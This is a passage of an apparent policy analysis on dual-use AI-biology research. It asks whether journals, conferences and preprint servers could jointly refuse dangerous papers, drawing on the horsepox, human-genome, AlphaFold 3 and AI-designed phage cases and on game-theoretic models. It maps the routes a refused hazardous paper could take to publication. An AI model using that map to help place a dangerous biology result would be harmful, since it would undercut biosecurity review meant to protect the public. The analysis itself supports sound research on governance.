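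Smith and Sandbrink report that, before the pandemic, medRxiv had declined work involving pathogens of pandemic potential. They do not say how many papers it declined or what became of them. Some may have gone to a journal or a different server, and others may have been left unpublished. Tracing these papers would provide better evidence than another retelling of the horsepox case, because it would start from the refusal and not from the publication.

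The horsepox paper partly escapes the selection effect because its refusals were public by August 2017, five months before it came out, when the outcome was still unknown. They were public because the WHO presentation and the company's announcements had already drawn attention to the work. Defense One correctly predicted at the time that the paper would probably appear at some point, citing the failed attempt to censor the bird flu studies. The case can therefore count as one fair trial. Publication would be four times as likely if 80% of refused papers get out as it would be if only 20% do, so the result is some evidence for the higher figure, but a few contrary cases would outweigh it.

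The case was also not typical. Evans was a senior scientist with a company behind him, no regulator had forbidden the work, and he had publicly argued that it contained nothing his field did not already know. A doctoral student whose editor raised concerns about misuse might well drop the paper. Reporters also covered the case because it was the first of its kind. When the same company later made another synthetic poxvirus, the response was so muted that Koblentz wrote about it in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If a journal had refused a paper on that virus, the press might never have reported the refusal.

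Publishers could answer much of this question from their own records. The Institute of Physics Publishing gave Chen and colleagues its records of 126,000 rejected manuscripts, and other publishers could let researchers trace papers refused on security grounds in the same way and report only totals. There would be few such papers, as Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern* implies. Even 20 or 30, followed from the day they were refused, would be far better evidence than the cases that happen to be public. The researchers would need to look for each paper's data, code and model weights as well as the paper itself.

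## Which venues would take a refused paper?

A paper that one journal had refused as dangerous could be submitted to several other venues. Some editors would never ask about misuse, others would ask and decide differently, and a preprint server might post the manuscript within days. The hypothetical group from the first section would lose something at most of these venues, usually prestige, but rarely enough to make publication pointless.

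There are other known examples besides the horsepox paper. In testimony to a National Academies committee, Harris (2016) described two manuscripts that journals had rejected over the previous decade or so because editors and authors could not agree on removing sensitive information. One described a way to make smallpox virus evade diagnostic tests, and its author published it elsewhere. The other modelled anthrax attacks from the air and inside buildings. Harris knew of no other such refusals in that period. Two cases are too few to give a rate, and Harris did not say whether anyone tried to publish the anthrax paper again.

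### Other leading journals

The group would lose least by sending the manuscript to another leading journal, where it would have a fair chance of publication. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), editors who received papers that could help someone make a virus more harmful or transmissible have almost always chosen to publish them in full. They usually asked the authors for more detail on safety and security, and often ran an editorial on the work's scientific value. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists the best-known cases: the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, experiments on two bird flu viruses, and horsepox. In each case, the editors and their advisers eventually favoured publication.

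Editors have also published papers against a government's wishes. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a 2005 analysis of how botulinum toxin in the US milk supply could kill hundreds of thousands of people. US health officials asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to hold it back, but the journal published it and argued in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry ultimately makes people safer. At the National Academies workshop in 2025, a participant complained that *Cell* had not been cautious enough with a paper on how a bat coronavirus could infect human cells.

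An editor who knew that another journal had refused a paper on security grounds might be more careful than the editors in these cases. But as the first section explained, the editor at the next journal usually doesn't know.

### Smaller journals and very large ones

If the leading journals all refused the paper, the group would submit it to lower-ranked journals, where written rules on dual-use research have been rare. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Holtcamp reports that 155 replied. Of these, 7.7% (about 12) had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without ever hearing the term "dual use", and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods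 of peer review.

A second survey, from 2011, covered 127 editors who served about 292 journals. Harris reports that nearly three-quarters of them accepted a responsibility to consider biosecurity when reviewing manuscripts, and about a third agreed that national security might require some sort of censorship. Yet nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one. Harris gives the same figure, 11 of 127, for editors with any experience of biosecurity review and for journals with a written policy, so one may be an error. Either would fit the low share Resnik found.

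These surveys are now dated. Hurst and Bobier (2025) found that roughly half of top life-science journals had a relevant policy, compared with 22% of top AI journals. Resnik's sample was random, while theirs consisted of leading titles, so the results don't show that the share rose from 8% to 50%. The newer count also leaves out the lower-ranked journals where a refused paper may go next.

An editor can refuse a dangerous paper without a written policy, and many journals may lack one because they have never needed it. *Environmental Health Perspectives* told authors in 2010 that it would take expert advice on worrying manuscripts, and two years later it had received none. But an editor who has never seen such a paper has also never had to find a virologist and a security specialist at short notice, and the group's manuscript might be the first. Editors did already have general advice. *Dual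 dual-use research of concern* (2011) advised them to consider changing or refusing a paper when the potential harm outweighed the benefit to society, though it is harder to judge when that is so.

Very large open-access journals accept any sound work, so a refused paper whose model works would meet their scientific standard. They may be stricter about security than small journals, however, because a big publisher can afford specialists and can apply one policy to all its titles. A small virology journal with a part-time editor would probably have had nothing like the standing committee that reviewed the horsepox paper for *PLOS ONE*.

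Publishers rely partly on what authors declare. Under Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, authors should disclose whether regulations treat their study as dual-use research of concern, and if so, name the approving authority and give a reference number. They should also describe how they contained any harmful material. This works reasonably well for experiments on a listed pathogen, but the disclosure applies only "where relevant regulations exist". The US policy of July 2026 generally exempts purely computational research. An American group with a genome-design model could therefore truthfully have nothing to declare, and an editor who relied on the declaration would get no warning.

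Publishers know that their methods have gaps. In September 2025 the World Health Organization brought together major publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, they reviewed author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. They also discussed inconsistent definitions of dual-use research, the difficulty of assessing AI, and the weaknesses that alternative publication routes create.

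A group that moved its refused paper to a lower-ranked journal would lose some readers and much of the career benefit, and resubmitting would delay publication by some months. None of this makes the paper much safer. Someone looking for a way to alter a virus has no reason to care about the journal's impact factor and can find the paper through a search engine in either journal. The delay helps only if the group has not posted a preprint and somebody uses the extra months to prepare a defence.

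### Journals outside the West

Western editors may suspect, on weak evidence, that a refused paper would end up in a laxer journal in China, India, Russia or Latin America. Musunuri and colleagues list ten countries that published heavily on the coronavirus, with each country's score for dual-use oversight in the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison of preparedness. The score, from 0 to 100, depends on whether a country actively oversees dual-use research and whether it has DNA orders screened against lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins. China and India scored 0, but so did Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Britain, Canada and Australia scored 33.3, and the United States scored 50.

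By this measure, the English-speaking countries score higher than the others, including most of Western Europe. The index rates governments, not editors, so a low score doesn't show that a country's journals would publish anything, whether the country is Germany or China. The ten countries also exclude Russia and all of Latin America. Most countries lack formal oversight anyway. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 25 have a framework for dual-use research.

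The scores also predate China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021. The law divides biotechnology research into three levels of risk and requires researchers to get approval or register before starting work at the upper two. In the same year, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. These are voluntary principles for scientists, one of which covers balancing benefit and harm when publishing results. The written rules for Chinese laboratories are therefore at least as broad as those in many European countries.

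But these rules mostly apply to the people who do the research. If a group in Europe or North America sent its refused manuscript to a journal in Beijing, no Chinese institution would have reviewed the project, and the outcome would depend on the journal's own practice. The journal could still follow a Western publisher's policy, because Western publishers produce many of China's English-language journals in partnership with Chinese institutions. Springer Nature, for example, publishes *Cell Research* with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

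What researchers lose by taking a refused paper to another journal depends on the journal and on where they work. *Cell Research* is prestigious anywhere. A national-language journal that the main citation databases do not cover would earn a Western researcher almost no credit, and few colleagues would read the paper. A group that cares about its careers is therefore unlikely to choose such a journal, even if its editor is lenient. A group that cared only about releasing the material could post it online more quickly.

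### Machine-learning conferences and workshops

A conference might suit the group better than any of these journals. Computer scientists treat a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, as a major publication, so those in the group would lose little by publishing there. The group's virologists, though, might have to explain the paper to a hiring committee that counts journal articles. Conferences also decide by a fixed date, within months.

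NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all have some form of ethics rule. Knight, Viberg and colleagues (2024) recount in *Emerging technologies and research ethics* that NeurIPS began to require an impact statement from authors in 2020 and switched to a checklist and ethics review in 2021. Recent versions of the checklist include a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. In recent years, ICML has required a statement about the wider effects of the work, and ICLR has had a code of ethics.

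Authors complete these forms themselves. Reviewers can then flag a paper that worries them, ethics reviewers look at the flagged papers, and the programme chairs decide. The process therefore depends heavily on an ordinary reviewer noticing the problem. Most reviewers at these conferences know machine learning well but know hardly any virology. They could judge whether the group's model predicts antibody escape better than earlier models, but might not see why better prediction is worrying.

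Approval from a university ethics board would not fill this gap. These boards protect research participants, and Knight and colleagues note that US boards have explicit instructions not to consider long-range effects, including the risks of a technology's widespread use. Training a model on published genomes may not involve any human participants. An author could therefore truthfully report that the project had met all the university's ethics requirements.

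In recent years ICLR has posted submissions on a public website, without the authors' names, while reviewers were still reading them. If an ICLR chair refused a paper on security grounds, anyone could already have downloaded it. The group could make its text public just by submitting it, and a refusal would deny it only the conference's endorsement. Journals and most other conferences keep a manuscript confidential while they consider it, so their refusal can still keep the text from the public.

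Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the main conferences. Their organisers typically recruit reviewers they know, accept short papers and review them lightly. Reviewers at a workshop on machine learning for biology may know more about viruses than those at the main conference, so they could be more likely to warn of a danger. But the organisers are volunteers with a few weeks to fill a programme, and they seldom have security advisers. A workshop paper brings modest credit, but many workshops do not count as formal publication, so the authors can present the work, establish that they had the idea first, and still send a longer version to a journal.

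### Preprint servers

Researchers whose paper is refused give up least by posting it as a preprint. The paper appears quickly, other researchers can cite it, and many journals will still consider it. A preprint lacks the endorsement of peer review, but a strong result in machine learning or genomics can still attract plenty of attention.

Servers do not all post whatever they receive. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening or moderation before posting. In 2022 they compared the public rules of the three servers that matter most here:

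| Server | Rule on dangerous content in 2022 | Signs of how staff applied it |
|---|---|---|
| medRxiv | Screened for material that could endanger patients or the public, which might include dual-use studies | Had declined work on potential pandemic pathogens, but accepted work on the COVID-19 virus during the pandemic |
| bioRxiv | Basic screening for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk | Had posted several papers on engineering viruses |
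| arXiv | No mention of dual use, safety or security in its account of moderation | Accepted papers in quantitative biology |

medRxiv is the strictest of the three, but the group is least likely to need it. It is for medical and health research, while a paper about a genome-design model would more naturally go to bioRxiv or, as machine learning, to arXiv. Even medRxiv changed its practice when the benefits seemed large enough, accepting work on the COVID-19 virus so that knowledge about new variants would spread quickly. That choice was defensible, and the group could make a similar argument about vaccines.

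A more recent study gives some idea of what bioRxiv lets through. Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 of its preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched their titles and abstracts for dangerous agents, relevant techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the titles and abstracts of the latest 1,000 and score each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might alter which species a virus can infect. They ran the scoring three times and flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. If the older search results were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550 papers, or roughly 1% of the preprints collected.

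This figure does not mean that bioRxiv should have refused 550 papers. One that Sharma and colleagues flagged was about how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species, which is an ordinary public-health question. The scoring is also unreliable. Nobody checked it against human experts on a large scale, and the model's scores varied too much from run to run to meet the usual standard for firm conclusions on any of the 17 criteria. When the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the average score fell from 1.16 to 0.19. They also labelled several criteria inconsistently in the paper. The study supports the conclusion that bioRxiv regularly posts work close to the subjects that worry security specialists, but it can't establish how much of that work is dangerous.

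Sharma and colleagues also write that bioRxiv had not meaningfully updated its dual-use policy since the rise of generative AI. They point out that existing oversight frameworks focus on particular agents and pathogens, whereas a biological AI model can produce new proteins or sequences that are not on any list. A screener who looks for the names of dangerous viruses would probably flag a paper on reconstructing one of them, but might pass a paper on a general genome model whose training data included human viruses, because the abstract might not name any.

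arXiv's most prominent recent change concerns volume. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it announced that from 1 October each submitter could post no more than two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. The cap would barely affect the invented group, which has one paper to post. If the researcher who usually submits had already used up the month's allowance, a co-author could do it or the group could wait a few weeks. A smaller pile of submissions might give moderators more time for each paper, but this would improve security only if they were also looking for hazards.

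Smith and Sandbrink suggest that servers could agree to honour each other's warnings. Without such an agreement, a group whose paper bioRxiv refused could submit it to arXiv the same afternoon. The group could also post it on its own website.

The harm would then depend partly on what came with the text. At the National Academies workshop, some participants thought code repositories such as GitHub were riskier than journals because anyone can copy a project there, modify it and share it. Others replied that much of the code on such sites is hard to run. One participant was more worried about packages that bundle a program with everything it needs, so that a user can start it without technical work. By that reasoning, a preprint that linked to a packaged copy of the group's model would be more dangerous than the same article in *Nature* with the weights under managed access.

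## Why do leading journals compete for landmark AI-biology papers?

A landmark paper brings a journal citations, press coverage and prestige, and it may encourage its authors to submit their next paper there. They can usually choose between at least two journals of similar prestige, which limits what any one editor can ask of them. Journals keep their negotiations confidential, so outsiders mostly have to infer this competition from its results. There appears to be no public record of a leading journal offering looser terms than a rival for an AI-biology paper.

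Celera's human genome paper (2001), AlphaFold 3 (2024) and the paper on AI-designed bacteriophages (2026) give some idea of how much editors will concede to get a paper they want. No journal is known to have refused any of them over fears of misuse, so they are only indirect evidence about security refusals.

### What the journal gains

A single paper barely moves the impact factor of a leading journal that publishes many others, because the impact factor is an average. Suppose a large journal published 1,600 papers over two years, and this year they drew 50 citations each on average. One more paper with 2,000 citations would raise the average by about 1.2. If a specialist journal had published 200 papers averaging 5 citations, the same paper would raise its average by almost 10. Judging by these invented figures, *Nature* would probably not bend a rule for the impact factor alone.

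Press coverage probably matters more. Reporters tend to treat a journal's publication date as the date of a discovery, even when specialists have known about it for months. Researchers posted the bacteriophage work on bioRxiv in September 2025, and *Science* published it on 6 August 2026. Four days later, Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* described the paper as "already old", but Zimmer (2026) had covered it in the *New York Times* the day *Science* published it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* gave journalists comments from scientists in Britain, Spain and New Zealand. In September, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) wrote in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the team had reported the result "last month".

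A journal known for a field's main results also attracts later papers. Brian Hie's group at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, which helped build the Evo models, has published in both leading journals. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) cites the group's papers on Evo 1 in *Science* (2024) and on Evo 2 and a method for designing new genes in *Nature* (both 2026). The bacteriophage paper itself went to *Science*. An editor who insisted on terms the group disliked could reasonably expect the group's next paper to go to the other journal, even though there is no sign that the group has ever threatened this.

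### How a rival journal helps the authors

Authors need journals too, whether they are companies or academics building careers. "Many companies want the Nature 'stamp' of approval", James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, said in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. A journal can therefore attach conditions to publication, unless they are so strict that the authors would do better elsewhere.

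Some invented numbers show where that point lies. The group with the viral genome model values publication at 100 points in its first-choice journal, 95 in a rival leading journal and 40 in a specialist journal. Each resubmission takes away 5 points for lost time. The first editor asks the group to put the weights under managed access, which would take away 20 points because fewer people would use and cite the model. Agreeing would leave the group with 80 points. It would therefore leave if it were certain that the rival would publish without conditions, since that is worth 90 points, but agree if its only alternative were the specialist journal, which is worth 35 after resubmission.

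Uncertainty about the rival helps the first editor. Suppose the rival might refuse, and the group would then have to go to the specialist journal after two resubmissions, which is worth 30. If *p* is the chance that the rival accepts, leaving is worth

90*p* + 30(1 − *p*),

which is more than 80 only if *p* is above about 0.83. Authors of an ordinary good paper are seldom that confident about a leading journal. Authors of a landmark paper might be. A company that can publicise its own work may not mind much if both journals refuse.

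### The human genome papers of 2001

In June 2000 a publicly funded international consortium and Celera Genomics, a company led by Craig Venter, announced at the White House that they had sequenced about 90% of the human genome. They didn't publish their papers until February 2001, after long negotiations over joint publication and access to data, as Russo reported in *Negotiating the Human Genome*. Both papers were originally planned for *Science*, according to Sandwalk's *The 20th anniversary of the human genome sequence* (2021), a blog post that quotes James Shreeve's book *The Genome War*.

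*Genome publishing* (Kestenbaum, 2001) reported that *Science* normally gave researchers unrestricted access to the data behind its papers but made an exception for Celera. Under the terms Smaglik (2000) described in *Nature*, publicly funded scientists could download up to one megabase (a million letters of DNA, or about one three-thousandth of the genome) without signing an agreement. Privately funded scientists had to promise not to commercialise their results or pass on the data.

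These terms suited people who studied one gene at a time better than people who compared whole genomes. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute co-wrote an open letter against them. Harold Varmus, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, had advised *Science* on the deal but asked what would happen when an academic also wanted to publish without sharing all the data. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, first supported the arrangement because it might encourage companies to release more data, but then decided that the terms for private scientists looked unworkable.

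The geneticist Michael Ashburner went further and told *Science* that he would cut all ties with it and advise his colleagues to do the same. He wrote that Celera wanted "the best of both worlds", meaning commercial advantage and academic credit. Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief, stood firm. The consortium withdrew its paper and submitted it to *Nature*. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry "Science", for the papers of the genome scientist John Sulston, describes the move as a protest against the Celera deal. Venter took the split calmly, remarking that "at least we both get our own covers". *Nature* published the consortium's paper on 15 February, and *Science* published Celera's the next day.

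Celera was in a strong bargaining position because it controlled the data and could keep selling access to them without publishing a paper. Kennedy presumably knew that the company could also approach *Nature*, but no offer from *Nature* to Celera is documented. The only documented move to a rival journal was by the consortium, which complained that *Science* had been too lenient. So a journal can also lose papers to a competitor by relaxing its rules, as *Science* lost one of two landmark papers in this case.

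*Science* made another exception after that loss. In April 2002 it published a rice genome from the company Syngenta, which kept the data in a private database, according to Genome Biology's *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002). Kennedy called the Celera arrangement "an aberration" in an interview for Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, but would not promise that it would never happen again.

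If *Science* had refused Celera's paper, researchers would have lost the company's account of its methods and findings, and perhaps their limited access to its sequence. They would still have had the consortium's data, which went online daily, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Dispute over human genome data*. Celera wanted to hold back more than the journal's rule allowed, whereas the invented group wants to release more than its editor thinks safe. But Celera's case suggests that authors may be able to get an exception to a written rule when a journal badly wants their paper.

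### AlphaFold 3

On 8 May 2024 *Nature* published AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. It predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. *Nature* had a policy of asking authors to make code available "without undue qualifications", as an essay in Undark (2024) pointed out, but it published this paper without the code. Readers got a web server for non-commercial use and pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run. At launch the server took ten requests a day, and users could not enter their own drug molecules.

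Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code and told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. They did not give him a chance to review the revised version.

*Nature*'s editors gave two reasons for the exception. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal considers many factors when making decisions about code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", and that pseudocode can support reproducibility when code is unavailable. In an editorial later that month, the editors argued that it was important for journals to work with companies so that company scientists could submit papers, because most of the world's research is privately funded and does not appear in peer-reviewed journals.

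Biosecurity probably explains little of the decision. John Jumper, one of the senior authors, said the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed a marginal risk. DeepMind gave a commercial reason, saying that a web server balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, an extract from *Nature*'s news coverage. Isomorphic was using the model to develop drugs. Within weeks, the developers said they were working to give academics the model, including its weights, within six months. They would have been less likely to say so if they had thought the weights were dangerous.

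The editorial's reason is more informative about competition. *Nature*'s editors were publicly worried about companies that never submit papers at all, which is a different and realistic worry from losing a paper to *Science*. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, argued that DeepMind should have used bioRxiv, or even a blog post, until it was ready to release everything, and DeepMind could have done either on the same day. Callaway (2026) reported in February on a newer Isomorphic tool that the company was keeping to itself, so a company can get attention for a model without sharing it.

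DeepMind therefore held most of the power, though it evidently wanted the journal's endorsement. *Science* may plausibly have made an offer, but none is documented. *Science* later published ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, in 2025, although the company had released the weights of only the smallest version. *Nature*'s editors could reasonably have guessed that their main rival would accept a partly closed model too.

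Other scientists influenced the terms more than the reviewers did. More than 1,000 had signed a protest letter by the end of May. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist who helped write it, accused *Nature* of holding academics and companies to different standards. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford called the paper "an advertisement and at best a white paper". Ashburner had said much the same of Celera's paper 23 years earlier.

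DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use. To get the weights, researchers had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, and at first only those with an academic affiliation were eligible, according to Goddard (2024) in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* notes that the code became open only after the petition. The timing suggests that the petition helped, but DeepMind may have been planning a release anyway.

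If *Nature* had refused the paper over the missing code, it would have withheld its endorsement and its published version of the paper, including the pseudocode. The protesters estimated that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months, and Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University had already started. An open alternative, OpenFold3, later appeared. So if an editor kept a hazardous model's code private but published a detailed description of the algorithm, that might only delay others from rebuilding the model.

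### The AI-designed bacteriophages and Evo 2

*Science* received the bacteriophage paper on 12 September 2025, and its first author announced the preprint on 17 September (King, 2025). The journal accepted the paper on 2 June 2026 and published it nearly eleven months after the announcement.

The paper describes the 16 working viruses mentioned in the first section, which the researchers modelled on ΦX174, a small virus that infects *E. coli*. Neither Evo 1 nor Evo 2 could reproduce ΦX174 from the opening letters of its genome without extra training on about 15,000 genomes from the virus's family. A mixture of the new viruses overcame two bacterial strains that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, but a mixture of its natural relatives could not.

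The retrained weights were the most useful part of the release for anyone who wanted to repeat the work, and they were available long before *Science* decided on the paper. *AI-Designed Phages*, an Asimov Press article about the preprint, says all the fine-tuned models were free to download from Hugging Face. According to Pappas, others had already adapted the open model to different tasks by the time the journal published the paper.

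The authors had little to lose from any condition that *Science* might have placed on the release of these materials, because they had already made them available to anyone who wanted them. A refusal would have denied them the journal's endorsement and the heavy press coverage in August, but the text, the main data and the weights would have remained public. Again no rival offer is documented, but *Nature* had published Evo 2 from the same group in March 2026 and was an obvious alternative. If *Science* had refused the paper on security grounds, it would have lost a prominent paper and achieved almost nothing.

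There was also a good case for publishing. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the team worked with a harmless strain. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, told the Science Media Centre that the risk was low because researchers had to test the designs one by one in a laboratory, and few worked. Simon Clarke of the University of Reading praised the team's restraint but warned that nobody could guarantee other scientists would be as careful.

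*Science* could still influence how people read the work. It ran a commentary by Tom Inglesby, a critic of the horsepox paper, and his Johns Hopkins colleague Moritz Hanke. They wrote that AI could now compose viral genomes but that the governance to steer it safely did not exist, as quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They also opposed using such training data to generate pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants. The paper advises future teams to consult safety and security professionals throughout a project. Publication in a leading journal probably brought these warnings to more readers, but it could not make anyone follow them.

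Evo 2 had also been fully public long before *Nature* published the paper. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Arc Institute's *evo2_7b*, so anyone may use, modify and redistribute them, including for profit. The smaller of the two main versions is a 13.8-gigabyte file, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. The Arc Institute reports that by the day *Nature* published, other papers had cited the preprint more than 200 times, and one team had distilled the model into a compact version that needed about 500 times less time and memory for its applications. The main safety measure, leaving out the viruses of humans, animals and plants, was also the developers' own choice, made before the preprint.

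The two leading journals have accepted very different terms for such work:

| Model or result | Journal | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | *Nature*, May 2024 | A web server and pseudocode; code and academic access to the weights six months later |
| ESM3 | *Science*, 2025 | Weights of the smallest version; larger versions through an online service |
| Evo 2 | *Nature*, March 2026 | Weights, code and data, all public for about a year before publication |
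| AI-designed bacteriophages | *Science*, August 2026 | Retrained weights, code and data, with the weights public before acceptance |

Neither journal seems to apply a single release standard to AI-biology models. The developers largely set the terms, sometimes for commercial reasons and sometimes because they believed in open science. If an editor asked the invented group for managed access, the editor could cite AlphaFold 3 as a precedent, and the group could cite Evo 2 as a counterexample.

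### When prestige favours the journal

Most authors have far less bargaining power than DeepMind or the Arc Institute. Researchers at the University of Vermont and the University of Colorado Boulder analysed more than 110,000 papers submitted to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. Editors at *Science* rejected about 80% of submissions without peer review. Papers with corresponding authors from the most prestigious institutions had an acceptance rate of 11.6%, against 3.4% for the least prestigious. The researchers could not judge the manuscripts' quality, so they do not know how much of this gap comes from better papers rather than famous names.

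These rates strengthen the first editor's position in the invented example. If the group thought it had an 11.6% chance at the rival journal, leaving would be worth only about 37 points, so it would accept conditions that took away up to 63. It would readily accept managed access, which takes away 20. A specialist journal could demand far less. If it offered 40 points and a similar journal was sure to offer 38, the group would leave over any condition that took away more than 7.

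The average acceptance rate understates a landmark paper's chances, though, and the figures predate today's AI-biology models. A group whose model designs working viral genomes would rightly expect more than an 11.6% chance of acceptance. But it would need to be at least 83% sure of acceptance before turning down managed access, and few researchers could be that sure when the journal rejects most submissions. So prestige probably gives leading editors real leverage over university groups that have not yet released their work, even when the work is very good. It gives them much less over a company with its own audience, and almost none over authors who have already posted everything.

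There is little direct evidence that editors have used this leverage for security. *Science* did accept restricted access to hazardous data for Microsoft's study of DNA-order screening, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal (*When AI Meets Biology*). But the authors had proposed the restriction, so the case doesn't show that an editor could impose one on unwilling authors.

An editor who imposed such terms might also face protests from other scientists. More than 1,000 people signed the letter demanding AlphaFold 3's code, while the letters against the horsepox paper came from several people. Many of the same complaints would apply to managed access, since researchers outside the approved group could not easily check the results or build on them. *Nature*'s editors may also have made it harder to cite security as a reason for restrictions by mentioning it for AlphaFold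 3, whose developers openly had commercial reasons for withholding the code.

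## What kind of collective action problem is this?

Refusing a dangerous paper keeps it from the public only if every other venue refuses it too. Joint refusal is therefore a weakest-link problem, in which the result depends on the venue most willing to publish. An editor may be willing because they think the paper is safe, or because they have doubts but don't want a rival to get it. Pooling judgements can help when editors disagree about the danger, but it does little when they agree about it and are competing for the paper.

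### How the odds depend on coverage

The earlier calculation for ordinary rejections extends to venues that differ in strictness. If venue *i* accepts with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others, and the authors are willing to try them all, the chance that the paper appears is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Take a paper that really is too dangerous to publish, and 20 venues that each recognise the danger 90% of the time. Each venue looks careful on its own, but the paper still appears with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Now suppose some of the venues agree to refuse it and keep their word:

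| Venues that have agreed | Venues still open | Chance that the paper appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 88% |
| 8 | 12 | 72% |
| 14 | 6 | 47% |
| 18 | 2 | 19% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

The first eight venues to join lower the paper's chance of publication by only 16 percentage points, while the last eight lower it from 57% to zero. Early members therefore give up papers for little visible benefit. The paper is more likely than not to be published until 14 of the 20 venues have joined.

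### When editors honestly disagree

The 88% does not depend on anyone being greedy or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a group in which each member can act alone and wants to act only if acting would benefit everyone. Each member estimates the benefit with some random error. Even if the errors average out to zero, the highest estimate will usually be too high, and the member who holds it is the one who acts. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

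In their model, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If an action's true value is −1, each member has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one member does is 58% in a group of five and 97% in a group of 20. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, applied this reasoning to the horsepox work. She quoted an example from the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis in which 100 scientists separately consider making the virus, and someone makes it unless all 100 decide against it.

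One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for members to share their evidence and reasoning, although this may spread the dangerous information, and people often still disagree afterwards. 80,000 Hours asked more than a dozen biosecurity experts about hazardous information for *Anonymous answers*, and many disagreed with one another. Editors also have to keep submissions confidential, which limits what they can share.

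A member could instead become more cautious without talking to anyone, by asking what the action would be worth if every other member had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if they estimate it at above 1. An editor could similarly ask, without breaching confidentiality, whether accepting a paper would still seem right if all the other journals had refused it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent, since those who know they are fallible act more carefully. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the full calculation, and an editor seldom knows how many other venues the authors would try.

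The remaining remedy is to let the group decide. Even letting the tallest member decide for everyone would remove the bias, because a larger group would no longer mean more chances for someone to act. A majority vote is more accurate. In the group of five, it cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 58% to 3%, provided that the outvoted members accept the result.

Some people object that progress often depends on those who ignore the majority, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends unilateral action on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also suggest that the curse may be a bigger problem in science now than before the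 Enlightenment, because science now rewards independence and originality.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but notes that institutions often catch the errors later. A chemist can reasonably advance a promising drug molecule despite signs of side effects, because later stages of development exist partly to find such problems. After publication, no later stage can take back what readers have already copied. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, thinly regulated areas and small chances of disaster. The invented group's viral genome model meets all three conditions.

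### When two journals compete

Now suppose the editors of two journals agree that a paper is dangerous. Publishing it would bring 6 points of prestige. If both journals are willing to publish, each has an even chance of getting the paper, worth 3 points on average. If the paper appears in either journal, both editors lose points, because they care about the harm and a scandal might bring stricter rules for everyone. The table gives journal A's payoffs for two possible sizes of that loss. Journal B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

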